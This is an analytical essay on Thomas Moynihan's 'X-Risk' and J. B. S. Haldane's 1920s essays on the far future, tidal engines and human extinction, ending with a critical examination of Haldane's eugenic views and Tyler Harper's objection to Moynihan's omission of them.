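# Thomas Moynihan's "X-Risk" and J. B. S. Haldane as a precursor of existential-risk thinking

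## Haldane's essays on science and the far future, 1923–1927

J. B. S. Haldane (1892–1964) was a British biologist and essayist. He, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright founded the mathematical study of how genes spread through populations (Joyner 2020, *A Dominant Character*). He read mathematics and classics at Oxford (Monk 2020, *JBS Haldane*) and never took a degree in science. Thomas Moynihan is a historian of ideas and an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *Thomas Moynihan*). His book "X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction" (2020) treats Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal as founders of modern thinking about the fate of the species.

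An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, meaning all that humanity and its descendants could still achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), he counts all intelligent life that began on Earth as "humanity", so descendants who are no longer *Homo sapiens* still belong to it. His definition also covers a humanity that survives but never comes close to achieving its potential.

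Longtermism is the view that shaping the very long-run future should be a central moral priority now. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad explain in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) that it means weighing effects thousands or even millions of years away. According to The Conversation's *Longtermism*, the philosopher William MacAskill coined the word in 2017, more than fifty years after Haldane's death.

### Science, power and morality in "Daedalus"

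Haldane set out his first long view of the future in a paper he read to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, on 4 February 1923. It became a short book the next year, and by June 1925 the American edition had reached its ninth printing.

Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, begins with two scenes from the First World War. In the first, a battle of 1915, great masses of black and yellow smoke tear up the ground while a few human figures, and soon fewer, are visible in the middle distance. The smoke is so much more conspicuous than the men that Haldane is tempted to see it as the real combatant and the men as its servants. In the second, three European guests at a dance in India look up at a great new star in the Milky Way. The popular theory among them is that two stars, or a star and a nebula, have collided. Haldane suggests that it may have been an inhabited world whose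 people destroyed it by a "too successful experiment" in induced radioactivity, the deliberate breaking down of atoms.

Haldane names neither the battle nor the star. The second scene is partly a joke, since he describes the lost world as one where too many people looked at the stars when they should have been dancing. Later in the same paper he writes that he does not much believe in induced radioactivity as a commercial proposition, so the scene is not a forecast of nuclear weapons. He uses both scenes to state the case against science, which is that it has released a power that may destroy mankind or, as the novelist Samuel Butler feared, one that will reduce people to the servants of machines.

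Haldane argues that a sufficiently general protest could still end scientific research, since it is a recent activity. But he cannot find a group with both the power and a reason to stop it. Capitalists protect scientists, even when they pay them badly, because research makes money. Competing nations would hardly give up the advantages of research even if they gave up war. The Labour Party, which he treats as the most likely alternative to the existing order in Britain, was the only party whose programme supported research. He thinks a collapse of civilisation would probably just postpone the problem. He also dismisses the idea that scientists will run out of things to discover, noting that G. K. Chesterton had written a novel in which hansom cabs were still running a century later, but one was in a museum within six years.

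This argument is about motives, and Haldane limits it to a world that keeps the economic and national systems of his time. It gives good reason to think that no government or class will halt research alone, but it does much less to rule out an agreement among all of them. Haldane goes on to predict that war will push nations towards a common government.

Haldane expects the largest changes to come from biology. He defines a "biological invention" as a new relationship between humans and other living things, or among humans, that belongs to biology rather than to physics, psychology or ethics. He counts six so far. People domesticated animals, then plants, then the fungi that make alcohol. A fourth prehistoric invention, which he describes only by its effects, turned a lover's attention to the face and breasts. The last two, killing bacteria and controlling conception, were recent.

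In Haldane's account, people treat a new machine as an offence against the gods but react to a new biological practice with disgust. His example is milk, which a cow produces for her calf and humans take to drink or let rot into cheese. Anyone who imagines drinking another of the cow's secretions will see how strange this is. Yet people who grow up with the practice find it natural and surround it with rules, so that milking a cow by electricity seems slightly improper. Haldane concludes that a biological invention tends to "begin as a perversion and end as a ritual". The title "Daedalus" comes from the same thought, since the gods punished Prometheus for stealing fire but did not punish Daedalus for arranging the breeding of the Minotaur, which Haldane calls the most monstrous act in legend.

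Haldane's rule suggests at most that disgust on first hearing of an invention is a poor guide to whether people will later accept it. It cannot show that the invention is good, or even that people will accept it. All six of his examples are practices that lasted, and he does not look for any that people tried, found repellent and dropped.

To show where biology might lead, Haldane invents an essay that a "rather stupid undergraduate" will read aloud 150 years later. The essay is best known for describing ectogenesis, the growing of a human embryo to birth outside the womb. It also describes a purple alga, created in 1940, that takes nitrogen from the air and doubles the yield of wheat. Food prices collapse and purely agricultural countries go bankrupt, which helps to cause unspecified disasters in 1943 and 1944. In 1942 one strain escapes into the sea and multiplies until the surface of the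 tropical Atlantic turns to jelly for two months. Plankton then evolve to digest it, and fish become plentiful enough to feed England. Haldane treats the episode as comedy, but in it the same organism unintentionally brings both ruin and plenty.

In the closing pages, Haldane answers the objection that man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He argues that science makes old evils worse until nobody can bear them. For centuries idealists had failed to persuade nations to give up war. Chemists and engineers then made war so destructive that governments formed the League of Nations, which he regards as a possible nucleus of a world state. He thinks it may take "another world-war or two" to convert the majority, and he grants that such a war might wreck the chance of world organisation for a couple of thousand years.

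This rests on Haldane's claim that virtues such as courage or loyalty are matters of degree, a mean between two extremes. When human power grows, the right amount changes, and an act that was once good can become bad. He argues that resignation in an epidemic was a religious virtue when nobody could do anything about disease, but deserves punishment once people understand hygiene. Patriotism was admirable when armies had weak weapons but endangers the world when they have strong ones. He concludes that scientists keep turning good into evil, whatever they intend, and that a fixed moral code is inadequate.

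Haldane therefore concludes that the prospect is hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers", and that "we cannot tell" whether humanity will survive its new powers. He shows how a disaster might frighten people into reform. His one example is the League of Nations, which was three years old when he spoke. The argument's weak point is that he gives no reason to expect humanity to survive the disaster that finally leads it to reform.

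In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Bertrand Russell (1924) replied that long experience of statesmen and governments had made him doubt Haldane's forecast. He argued that science does not make people kinder but helps those in power do what they already want, which he thought was mostly bad. Even if physiologists found an injection that produced benevolence, they would have to take it themselves before they would think of giving it to the world's rulers. Russell also wanted a world government, but he expected it to come through one group, perhaps the United States, dominating the rest by force. He thought it would be cruel at first and might soften later. He ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

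### The end of the Earth in "The Last Judgment"

"Daedalus" looks ahead a few centuries, while "The Last Judgment" covers forty million years. The Spectator's *This Week's Books* (1927) praised the later essay in February, after it had appeared in The Graphic, an illustrated weekly. It is the last essay in the collection that Haldane published that December.

In *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, Haldane (1927) starts by listing ways the world might end. The Sun might split in two, as he believed many stars had done. It might cool, though not for a very long time. It might explode, in which case the Earth would have the chances of "a butterfly in a furnace". A comet might strike, but nothing more than a few miles across had hit the continents in hundreds of millions of years. A passing body might drag the Earth out of its orbit, though he puts the odds against this in the next million years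 at more than a thousand to one. He classes all of these as accidents, like death in a railway crash. The Moon's motion, however, must eventually change the Earth even if no accident happens.

Without human intervention, this would take far longer than he could imagine. Forty million years ago our ancestors were something like monkeys, and he feels able to picture a change of that size in our descendants. Four hundred million years ago they were primitive fish, and he cannot imagine a change that large. He therefore has humans speed things up by using the tides for power.

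The story is a broadcast to infants on Venus, in which a descendant of human colonists explains how human life on Earth ended. After people burned all the coal and oil, they turned to the tides for power. The world united and its population settled at about twelve thousand million. By the year five million, people lived for about 3,000 years and had almost abolished pain. They drew fifty million million horsepower from the tides (about 37 million gigawatts), heated large parts of the planet and remodelled the continents. They spent most of their effort on friendship, love, art and music. Scientific discovery was nearly over, and human evolution had stopped because people liked the human form as it was.

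In Haldane's story, humans were happy and never looked more than a million years ahead. By the year eight million a few began to worry and to suggest settling other planets. Early expeditions failed. Those who reached the Moon could not return, and the inhabitants of Mars annihilated both parties that landed there. Since life on Earth was pleasant, almost the only volunteers were people who had lost their mates or could not be happy anyway. By the year twenty-five million everyone could know that the Moon's end, and perhaps the Earth's, was only a few million years off, but they still took no effective measures. In the narrator's words, most people viewed "the death of their species with less aversion than their own". The narrator compares this with how earlier nations burned their coal, including the inhabitants of a North Atlantic island who were the first to dig it up and the first to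 run out.

In Haldane's text, a minority of a few hundred thousand decide to leave Earth. Their departure takes more than ten thousand years of preparation, and nearly everybody stays behind and dies. The Ashburton Guardian's *From Earth to Venus* (1927) instead described a hurried departure by most of the human race.

Venus was too hot and had too little oxygen, so the minority changed themselves to fit it. They chose the parents of each generation, and anyone unwilling could withdraw. After ten thousand years they had a race that could live on a tenth of the Earth's oxygen pressure, with a body temperature six degrees higher. Developing a tolerance for still greater heat took much longer. They then sent 1,734 projectiles, of which 11 landed safely. The crews of the first two died. The third carried bacteria, developed over ten thousand years in the laboratory, which wiped out the native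 life of Venus and cleared the planet for the newcomers.

The colonists went on altering themselves. They gained a magnetic sense and a sense for radio waves, through which each person heard the voice of the community, awake or asleep, and could not shut it out. They recovered the sense of pain because it aids survival. They lost pride, pity, and personal preference in choosing a mate. The last crew to arrive from Earth could no longer have fertile offspring with the colonists, who used them for experiments.

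The colonists watch from Venus as the Moon breaks up. A last message reports that Earth's population has gone underground everywhere except in Antarctica. Fragments of the Moon bury the tropics many kilometres deep, and the oceans boil.

The narrator treats this as a minor event. The colonists plan to resettle the Earth in about 35,000 years, when the debris has stopped falling. They are breeding a dwarf race with short legs and thick bones for Jupiter, and they use centrifuges to kill off those who cannot stand strong gravity. In about 250 million years the solar system will enter a region crowded with stars, and they hope to reach planets there, although only a few projectiles in every million would arrive. Their ideal is for humanity's heirs to control all the matter in the galaxy that can support life within the galaxy's remaining life of at least eighty million million years, and the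 broadcast closes by noting that there are other galaxies.

### How the tides bring down the Moon

The Moon's gravity raises tides in the oceans, and friction between these tides and the turning Earth slows the Earth's rotation. A tidal power station adds to the friction, because the energy it collects comes from that rotation. As the Earth slows, the day grows longer, and the angular momentum it loses passes to the Moon, which moves into a wider orbit and takes longer to go round.

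Eventually the day and the month become equal, and the Moon hangs still over one side of the Earth. It then raises no moving tide. But the Sun does, and people go on using that tide, so the Earth slows further. Now the Moon circles faster than the Earth turns, and everything reverses: the tides hold the Moon back instead of pushing it on, and it spirals inward. When it comes close enough, the Earth's pull on its near side tears it apart. Haldane gives these dates:

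| Year | State of the Earth and Moon |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | The day is twice its present length. The Moon is 20 per cent further away and the month is a third longer. |
| 17,846,151 | The day and the month both last 48 present days. |
| 25,000,000 | The Moon is back at its present distance. |
| 36,000,000 | The Moon is at a fifth of its present distance and raises the sea by some 200 metres. |
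| About 39,000,000 | The Moon breaks up. |

In an epilogue Haldane writes that he believes the numbers are correct, but he leaves it to engineers to judge whether anyone could use tidal power on such a scale. Most of the numbers do hold. Tides can drive a moon outward or draw it inward, and Mars's moon Phobos, which circles faster than the planet turns, is slowly falling towards it. The distances also fit, because tides transfer angular momentum from the Earth to the Moon but cannot destroy it. An Earth that turned half as fast would have pushed the Moon out by about a fifth. The same calculation gives a day and month of about 48 present days when the two become equal.

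The essay's figure for power use, fifty million million horsepower, is too high for its timetable. The Earth's rotation holds about 2 × 10²⁹ joules of energy. At fifty million million horsepower, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, people would use all of it in under 200,000 years. The narrator needs it to last almost thirteen million, from the year five million until the day equals the month. An earlier figure in the essay, one million million horsepower, would slow the Earth at roughly the pace described, so Haldane's timetable works without the later growth in demand.

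He was also wrong to call this the most probable end of the planet. He thought that the Sun would shine for at least a trillion years, and that without tidal engines the day would take 50 billion years to match the month. According to Bostrom, the Earth will stay habitable for only about a billion years before the expanding Sun overheats it. On those figures, the Sun would end life on Earth long before the Moon could. The irrigated Mars and habitable Venus also reflect the astronomy of the 1920s.

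### The narrator's values and Haldane's own

The narrator feels no great regret for the people of Earth. According to the broadcast, happiness "does not summate", so ten million happy people are not a million times better than ten. But ten million people who act as one form a super-organism, which is something new and greater. The old race would have achieved no more even if it had lasted a thousand million years.

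Quoting this as Haldane's opinion would be a mistake. In the epilogue he calls the society on Venus a "monstrous ant-heap" and places his own ideal somewhere between it and the pleasure-seeking Earth. He sees no reason why the future should conform to his ideals, and suggests that the Pilgrim Fathers were happier under James I than they would have been in Coolidge's America. He made both societies unattractive partly because a forecast that merely granted its author's wishes would be a bad one.

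Yet Haldane also argues in the epilogue that people have a duty to consider how large a plan they might belong to, "whether it be God's or man's". He points out that recorded history is to the age of the Earth as two or three days are to recorded history, and that national and even international aims reach no further than a few lifetimes. In his view, most good actions only hold off chaos. He thinks those who create new ideas may be doing more, and that the highest duty of everyone else is to help them.

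On the last page, Haldane writes in his own voice that humanity can escape the end of its world if it enlarges its will as it has enlarged its intellect, and that otherwise "man and all his works will perish eternally". He then restates the choice in terms close to the narrator's view. Either the human race will prove that its destiny lies in eternity and infinity, and that the individual's value is negligible beside that destiny, or the Earth will end as a dead star. Haldane had rejected the ant-heap a few pages earlier, but he does not explain how someone who considers the individual's value negligible could object to it.

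## Moynihan's case for Haldane as an early thinker on existential risk

At the end of "The Last Judgment", Haldane treats human extinction as something people can foresee and might still escape. Moynihan thinks nobody could have had this thought before modern times. He argues in *X-Risk* that the sciences and philosophy of the Enlightenment made the idea of existential risk possible, and that the idea is not a secular version of religious prophecy.

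### Why Moynihan thinks extinction is a modern idea

People have probably always told stories about the end of the world, but in religious stories of the apocalypse the end has a purpose. A god judges the living and the dead, and life usually goes on in heaven or in a new creation. Extinction has no purpose or lesson, and it leaves no one in the universe to find anything good or bad. Moynihan says that apocalypse "secures a sense of an ending", while extinction "anticipates the ending of sense", according to the podcast Hear This Idea's summary of an interview with him, *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*.

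Holding the modern idea therefore means accepting that everything people value could disappear and never return. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, Moynihan (2020) argues that no one accepted this until a few centuries ago. The article, adapted from his book, is a timeline in four phases.

Moynihan calls the first phase, which lasts until 1600, "indestructible value". Ancient philosophers described great catastrophes and ruined worlds, but they believed that every possibility in nature is eventually realised, so whatever is lost will come back. The Roman poet Lucretius is the hardest case for Moynihan because he wrote of humankind perishing. But he also held that nothing is truly destroyed and that every loss is made up in time.

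In the second phase, "cosmic nonchalance" (1600–1800), astronomers accepted that planets and suns could be destroyed. But they assumed the universe was full of other inhabited worlds, so they thought the loss of one did not matter much. Hear This Idea gives the example of Immanuel Kant, who was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants.

Several discoveries and arguments weakened this confidence. Fossils showed that species had died out, although the naturalist John Ray preferred to think that the missing animals still lived in unexplored countries. By 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach suggested that humans might be unique to the Earth and would disappear with it for good. Joseph Lalande calculated the chance of a comet hitting the Earth in 1773. Kant himself later argued that people may like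 to think the amount of value in the universe is constant, but that this does not make it true.

The third phase, "cosmic loneliness", runs from 1800 to 1950. Moynihan writes that many people now accepted extinction as plausible and irreversible but did not yet think it likely enough to worry about. The fourth, "astronomical value", begins around 1950, when nuclear weapons made extinction a matter of government policy.

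The argument is strong because it does not depend on earlier people being ignorant or devout. Someone who did not believe in an afterlife could still think, as Lucretius did, that lost things return, and would then have little reason to prevent extinction. The argument also explains why people could calculate a risk well and not be alarmed by it. In 1796 Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out that the small yearly chance of a comet striking the Earth adds up over long periods, but he stayed calm because he was confident that civilisation would emerge again.

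It is harder to show that nobody *could* have had the idea earlier, since the evidence is what a small number of educated people wrote down and later generations preserved. Moynihan accepts that this record is incomplete, and he has said what would change his mind. He borrows from Haldane, who was asked what would shake his confidence in evolution and answered "a Precambrian rabbit". Moynihan's equivalent would be a text from 300 BC with as much insight or detail about humanity's future as the work of Toby Ord, a present-day philosopher of existential risk. He admits that this test favors his own side. A brief ancient remark about permanent extinction would not meet it, even though it would show that someone could have had the idea.

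### Where Haldane fits

Haldane belongs to the third phase, and his estimates of the danger fit it well. The best evidence besides "The Last Judgment" is "Man's Destiny", an essay collected in *The Inequality of Man* (Haldane, 1932). There he writes that the Sun might swell up for a time and roast everyone, or that a new disease might kill all or almost all of mankind, but that nothing in science makes "such up-to-date versions of the Apocalypse very probable".

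Haldane fits less neatly with Moynihan's contrast between apocalypse and extinction. He opens "The Last Judgment" by comparing his subject with the Book of Revelation, and objects to Revelation's scale. Human misbehaviour might provoke a creator into wiping out one planet, he writes, but hardly all the stars. He prefers Ragnarok, the Norse end of the world, because there mankind dies as one episode in a larger conflict. So far Haldane's view agrees with Moynihan's contrast, since the universe does not end with humanity.

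In the epilogue, though, Haldane still expects the universe to have purposes. He doubts only that its main purpose is to prepare human souls for happiness. He mentions the philosopher Samuel Alexander, who suggested that the world is working towards a new kind of being, as far above mind as mind is above life. Haldane says his story expresses some implications of this view, without committing himself to it. He no longer believes that humanity is guaranteed a part in the universe's plans, which is enough for him to take extinction seriously, but he has not concluded that all meaning would end with us.

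### The "first coherent synthesis"

In his entry for about 1930, Moynihan credits Haldane and Bernal with the "first coherent synthesis" of ideas on seven themes. Most of the names for these themes are newer than the essays. Bostrom, for instance, introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. The comparison therefore has to be based on what Haldane described rather than the terms he used.

| Theme | What Haldane wrote |
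|---|---|
| Long-term potential | Our descendants may excel us by far more than we excel worms or jellyfish ("Man's Destiny"). |
| Existential risk | Accidents in space and a disaster of people's own making ("The Last Judgment"); disease, war and slow decline ("Man's Destiny"). |
| Space colonisation | Humans settle Venus and plan to go on to Jupiter and the stars ("The Last Judgment"). |
| Astroengineering, or engineering on the scale of planets and stars | Tidal engines slow the Earth's rotation, and the settlers draw power from the heat inside Venus ("The Last Judgment"). |
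| Transhumanism | The settlers acquire new senses and lose some human emotions ("The Last Judgment"). |
| Bioenhancement, or the use of biology to improve human abilities | Ectogenesis, and a drink that increases stamina ("Daedalus"). |
| Civilisational pitfalls | People are too contented to look ahead ("The Last Judgment"); governments or churches suppress research ("Man's Destiny"). |

All seven themes appear in Haldane's work, although transhumanism and bioenhancement overlap so much that they are nearly one. The stamina drink was real. In "Daedalus", Haldane reports a German physiologist's finding that about seven grams of acid sodium phosphate raised a man's capacity for prolonged muscular work by about 20 per cent. A group of coal miners took it for nine months, and Haldane thought it might become as ordinary as tea.

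Bernal added more to astroengineering than to any other theme. The people in Haldane's "The Last Judgment" melt the Greenland ice cap and sail between planets on metal foil pushed by sunlight, but they always live on planets. In a book first published in 1929, Bernal added large artificial worlds floating in space and human brains kept alive inside machines, whereas Haldane's settlers change by breeding.

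Haldane had kept his own wishes out of his forecast, a rule Bernal also shared. *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (Bernal, 1970, a later edition) begins by separating "the future of desire and the future of fate", which Bernal thinks human reason has never learnt to tell apart.

"The Last Judgment" alone is the best evidence for calling this a synthesis, because each theme in it depends on another. The demand for energy causes the disaster, the only escape is to another planet, and humans need different bodies to live there. Those bodies also make it possible to settle further planets. A writer who was simply interested in all seven subjects would not have needed to connect them this way.

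"Man's Destiny" connects danger and potential more directly, without a story. Haldane writes that there is no theoretical limit to material progress short of conscious control over every atom in the universe. He expects the first space travellers to die, as the pioneers of gliding did, but sees no reason why later ones should not settle other planets. He also thinks it about as likely as not that people will suppress scientific research before they learn to control their own evolution. Evolution would then take its usual course, which is downwards. The ancestors of oysters had heads, he notes, and humans may lose their intelligence just as easily. He thinks the outcome depends largely on "the events of the next few centuries".

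In Moynihan's account, fear of degeneration had pushed aside fear of extinction after Darwin. Haldane treated degeneration as a cause of extinction. The bad outcome he thought most likely was a golden age followed by a decline so slow that it could go unnoticed, then barbarism, and finally extinction.

### Odoevsky, Fyodorov and Tsiolkovsky

Moynihan does not claim that Haldane or Bernal had these ideas first, and his timeline dates most of them earlier. He finds the first notions of long-term human potential in the 1790s, in writers such as the Marquis de Condorcet.

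Moynihan traces the idea of human-caused extinction back to 1844 and the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky. Reacting to Thomas Malthus's theory of overpopulation, Odoevsky imagined a world so crowded and short of resources that civilisation collapses and humanity blows itself up. He also imagined people moving their economy off the Earth to avoid this.

Two other Russians, Nikolai Fyodorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, argued in the 1890s that humanity could survive in the long run only by leaving the Earth. In 1895 Tsiolkovsky described a sphere built around the Sun to collect all its energy, a larger astroengineering project than anything in Haldane's work.

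The Russians weaken the claim of a first synthesis more than the timeline suggests. Fyodorov and Tsiolkovsky were Russian cosmists. Hear This Idea describes the cosmists as hoping to achieve immortality, transform human nature and take control of the cosmos. Counting the warnings about extinction, they collectively covered most of the seven themes. They also hoped to resurrect their ancestors and mixed their forecasts with Orthodox theology.

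Whether Haldane came first therefore depends on what "coherent" means. If it means that one writer derives the themes from one another using known science, Haldane has a good claim, since he works from evolution and the physics of tides and sometimes gives odds. If it means only that the themes form a single vision of the future, the cosmists probably preceded him. A safer claim is that Haldane and Bernal produced an early synthesis that did not need theology.

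### Would civilisation recover?

In the same entry, Moynihan says Haldane also noted that if civilisation collapsed and humanity survived, there was "no guarantee" that advanced civilisation would develop again. This is important to Moynihan's argument because he thinks the expectation of recovery had kept people like Laplace calm. He writes that even after the First World War, many believed that human-like beings would inevitably evolve again.

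In "Daedalus", however, Haldane had taken the more comfortable view that a worldwide collapse would probably only postpone the problem of scientific progress by a few thousand years. He gave no reason for expecting a recovery.

"Man's Destiny" contains the passage that matches Moynihan's claim. Haldane writes that all civilisation apparently goes back to one source less than ten thousand years ago, possibly in Egypt. It is a complicated invention that people have probably made only once, and "if it perished it might never be made again". When invaders wrecked Roman Britain, missionaries and others could bring civilisation back from Italy and Ireland. But a world war followed by revolutions might destroy it everywhere at once, leaving nowhere to bring it back from.

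This essay may be older than the 1932 collection suggests. Haldane writes that forty-one years have passed since chemists first produced mustard gas. If he was counting from Victor Meyer's well-known synthesis of 1886, he was writing in 1927. That would be the same year as "The Last Judgment" and four years after he read "Daedalus" to the Heretics.

Haldane had become less confident by then, but it would be too much to say that he reversed his opinion. It is consistent to believe that civilisation would probably recover and that it might not, and he never withdraws the earlier remark. In another essay in the 1932 book, on science in Western civilisation, he wonders whether a society can absorb only so many new ideas before it "must take a rest in barbarism". The word "rest" suggests that the barbarism would be temporary. "Man's Destiny" did add a new reason for doubt, and Moynihan's "no guarantee"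 is a fair summary of it.

Haldane's reason now looks weaker, because archaeologists think that farming and cities began independently in several parts of the world, including the Americas. People have therefore invented civilisation, in the broad sense, more than once. His argument works better for modern science and industry, which arose only once. He also missed a stronger reason to doubt that civilisation could recover. In "Daedalus" he had predicted that coal and oil would run out within centuries, but in "Man's Destiny" he does not ask how survivors would rebuild an industrial society without them.

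Haldane also kept some hope that something would replace us. If humanity declines and dies out, he hopes it will have spared the rat, "an animal of considerable enterprise" with as good a chance as any other of evolving towards intelligence. He is partly joking, and he doesn't claim that the rat will succeed. Still, this is the old consolation that Moynihan describes, and it appears in the same essay that supplies Moynihan's best evidence against it.

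Haldane thought the collapse slightly less likely than not. He thought it would probably happen if weapons improved as much in the next century as they had in the last, but he did not expect them to. He reasoned that explosives could hold little more energy than they already did unless someone tapped atomic energy, which he considered "wildly unlikely". The United States used atomic bombs in 1945, which by Haldane's own reasoning removed his main ground for optimism. According to Moynihan, this is also when people began to treat extinction as a practical problem.

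### Moynihan's purpose, and an earlier reading of Haldane

Moynihan first studied English, in a setting where scholars still respected Jacques Derrida, Michel Foucault and other critics of the idea of progress. He told Hear This Idea that historians in this tradition often try to "delegitimise" the values people hold today. He wanted to counter them with cases of clear progress, and he chose human extinction partly because he could find hundreds of books about the apocalypse but none about extinction.

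A historian who looks for progress has a reason to notice whatever in the past resembles the present. The seven themes show this effect, since they sort Haldane's essays under headings that existential-risk researchers would use today. Neither his hopes for a cosmic purpose nor his rat has a heading. The essays support nearly all of the entry, but it lists what Haldane got right by later standards rather than explaining what he was trying to say.

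The historian Mark Adams attempted such an account in 2000, twenty years before "X-Risk". Adams complained that scholars had largely ignored "The Last Judgment". He read it as the sequel to "Daedalus" and as Haldane's attempt to update H. G. Wells's picture of the future with the new biology. He thought it was Haldane's lifelong credo and unified his science, politics and popular writing.

The closing lines of the two essays give Adams some support. In both, Haldane warns that "man and all his works" will be lost unless people meet a condition. If he wrote both essays in the same year, the repetition shows only what he believed then. But he returned to the subject near the end of his life, in a 1963 paper on the biological possibilities for the human species over the next ten thousand years.

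Adams and Moynihan agree that the essay is important, but Moynihan sees its central idea as the discovery that humanity has a vast future to lose, while Adams sees it as what biology could make of human beings. "Man's Destiny" supports Adams's reading. In "The Last Judgment" Haldane writes that humanity can survive only if it enlarges its will, but in "Man's Destiny" he is much more specific and says that people must learn to control their own evolution, as they are learning to control that of their domestic plants and animals.

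## The objection that Moynihan leaves out eugenics

When Haldane wrote that people must learn to control their own evolution, that project was usually called eugenics, the attempt to improve a human population by controlling who has children. Charles Darwin's cousin Francis Galton had started the movement in 1883, and by the 1920s it had supporters on both the left and the right. International Socialism's *From eugenics to scientific racism* lists among them the economist John Maynard Keynes, the architect of Britain's welfare state William Beveridge, and Haldane himself.

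Tyler Harper, who was then teaching environmental studies at Bates College, reviewed "X-Risk" for the Los Angeles Review of Books in *Elites Against Extinction* (2021). Harper objects that the word "eugenics" does not appear, by Harper's own count, in the book's 424 pages, and calls the omission "glaring, dangerous, and obviously intentional".

Two of Harper's examples concern Haldane. Moynihan describes Haldane's eugenics as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". He also suggests that Haldane's interest in ectogenesis anticipates Shulamith Firestone, an American feminist who argued in 1970 that artificial reproduction could free women from childbearing. According to Harper, Moynihan fails to mention that Haldane thought of ectogenesis as a tool of eugenics. Harper concludes that Moynihan wants to rehabilitate eugenics under newer names, and quotes Moynihan's statement that the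 way to the future is "the path of bioenhancement".

Harper concedes that Haldane was a staunch anti-imperialist who died an Indian citizen, and that many eugenicists thought they were fighting inequality. He once sat on a panel with Moynihan, found him thoughtful and modest, and does not suspect a malicious conspiracy. But he argues that a historian who enlists Haldane in the fight against extinction must also deal with Haldane's record on eugenics.

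Harper does not show that the omission was intentional. Moynihan could have overlooked eugenics, without wanting to hide it, because he was looking for progress in ideas or because he used present-day headings. It is easier to settle whether he misdescribes Haldane, because Haldane wrote about eugenics at length.

### Ectogenesis and selective breeding in "Daedalus"

In the imaginary student essay in "Daedalus", two scientists produce the first ectogenetic child in 1951, using an ovary from a woman killed in an aeroplane accident. The technique improves until one ovary yields an egg every month for up to twenty years, and nine in ten of those eggs can become children. At those rates, a single ovary could produce more than 200 children, so a small number of women could supply a whole generation.

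The news causes a sensation because deaths already outnumber births in most civilised countries. France adopts the method first and by 1968 is producing 60,000 children a year. Governments then also use it to select a small proportion of men and women as parents of the next generation. Each generation writes more first-class music and commits fewer thefts than the last. The student believes that without ectogenesis civilisation would have collapsed because of "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population".

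Harper quotes this line as Haldane's opinion, but the speaker is the imaginary undergraduate, and Haldane seems to be making fun of him. The student remarks that early eugenicists made themselves hated by the classes they "somewhat gratuitously regarded as undesirable parents", then calls people undesirable himself a few pages later. Harper also quotes Haldane's prediction that the scientist will become proud of a "ghastly mission", as though the mission were eugenic. In Haldane's text, the sentence follows several pages on religion and morality, and the mission is to destroy established beliefs.

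These mistakes do not refute the objection, because Haldane then discusses the student's forecast in his own voice. He finds ectogenesis "neither impossible nor improbable", and thinks that separating reproduction from sexual love would make mankind free in a new sense. Selective breeding might then change a nation's character as quickly as politicians change its institutions. He imagines election posters that promise more musicians, more girls, or a prehensile tail for the voter's great-grandchildren. The posters are jokes, but he seriously expects people to apply to themselves the methods they already use on animals.

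Earlier in the paper, Haldane ridicules the eugenic official, a compound of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer", who would assign people partners on the advice of a medical board. He writes that Plato had the same idea 2,300 years ago and that it shows little knowledge of human nature. But he does not object to the official's aim, and he adds that eugenicists will probably attain their ends in a very different manner. That manner is ectogenesis, which would let a state choose the parents of the next generation while leaving people free to love whom they liked.

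Haldane does warn that ectogenesis would be "intolerable" under the existing relations between classes and sexes, and he welcomes this as one more pressure for reform. This gives Moynihan's comparison with Firestone some basis, because Haldane saw that the technique would upset the position of women. But he does not propose it for their sake. He admits to being "Victorian enough" to hope that family life will survive, and the benefit his student dwells on is better breeding.

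### "Eugenics and Social Reform"

Haldane discussed eugenics in his own voice rather than a fictional speaker's in "Eugenics and Social Reform", an essay in the same 1927 collection as "The Last Judgment". He begins by complaining that the extreme right in Britain and some of the worst enemies of liberty in America were using the science of heredity to support their politics.

He first argues that sterilising people with hereditary defects would achieve very little, because unaffected people transmit many of these conditions. He believed this was true of much of what doctors then called feeble-mindedness. Even if the state sterilised every feeble-minded person, he writes, eliminating the hereditary form would take hundreds of generations.

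The arithmetic supports Haldane where a condition appears only in people who inherit the same faulty gene from both parents. If one birth in 10,000 is affected, the faulty version makes up one in a hundred copies of the gene, and about one person in fifty carries it without knowing. If its starting frequency is q and no affected person has children, its frequency after n generations is q/(1 + nq). A frequency of one in a hundred would therefore take a hundred generations to halve, and one birth in 40,000 would still be affected. Haldane also expected that any such law would be applied unjustly to the poor.

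He took the difference in birth rates between classes more seriously. Before the war, every thousand married teachers under fifty-five had 95 children a year, compared with 103 for doctors, 150 for carpenters and 267 for general labourers. Haldane called this pattern an evil because he believed that mental ability was strongly hereditary and that the abler poor tended to rise into richer classes. Part of his evidence for heredity was that siblings resemble each other in school performance as closely as in eye colour, which does not depend on upbringing. But siblings share a home as well as genes, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

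Haldane's remedies were socialist. He thought that richer parents had few children because they wanted to pay for schooling and leave legacies, while the poor lacked contraception and decent housing. He therefore recommended breaking up large estates, improving state schools, offering more scholarships and spreading knowledge of birth control. He thought that anyone who cared about eugenics as much as some people claimed to should support abolishing inherited property entirely. He argued that the only ways to slow a group's growth were to massacre it or to give it "the greatest practicable amount of liberty, education, and wealth". He offered the same advice, with some sarcasm, to those who wanted fewer Black Americans or Indians, and did not tell them that they were wrong to want this.

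The essay ends by saying that civilisation "stands in real danger from over-production of 'undermen'", but that if it perishes in this way, a governing class that preferred wealth to justice will be to blame. Except for the part about blame, this is the same as the undergraduate's opinion. Haldane did hold this view, at least by 1927, but Harper chose a poor quotation to show it.

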